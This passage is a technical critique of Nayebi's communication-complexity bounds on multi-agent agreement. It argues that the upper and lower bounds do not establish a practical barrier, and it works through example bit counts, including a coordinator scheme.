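A task with 100 yes-or-no features has about $10^{30}$ states, so the first term is enormous. The paper concludes that alignment is impractical for large task spaces, but the formula is an upper bound. It shows that one procedure is slow, and a faster one may exist. Aaronson had earlier shown that two agents who start with the same beliefs need a number of messages that doesn't depend on $D$.

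Only a lower bound could establish a barrier, and Nayebi's lower bound does not contain $D$. Under this bound, some problems require on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits of communication. In the proof, each agent holds a random number and all must agree on a scaled sum. Any two agents need to exchange about $\log_2\frac{1-\delta}{2\varepsilon}$ bits, and summing over all pairs gives the total for one task. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 5.6 bits per pair, or 2.8 million bits for 1,000 agents.

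The addition counts the same information repeatedly. Each agent could send a rounded number to one coordinator, who adds them up and sends everyone the total. With 16 bits for each number and 26 for the total, this takes about 42,000 bits. The argument therefore doesn't support the factor $N^2$, although the number of bits still grows with the number of agents and tasks. Growth in the number of tasks matters only if each task needs separate agreement. Tasks that share a common structure may need much less communication.

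Nayebi also studies agents with limited computing power and noisy messages, and finds further slowdowns that are exponential in the size of the task space. These too are running times for particular procedures, so they don't rule out a faster way for real systems to reach agreement.
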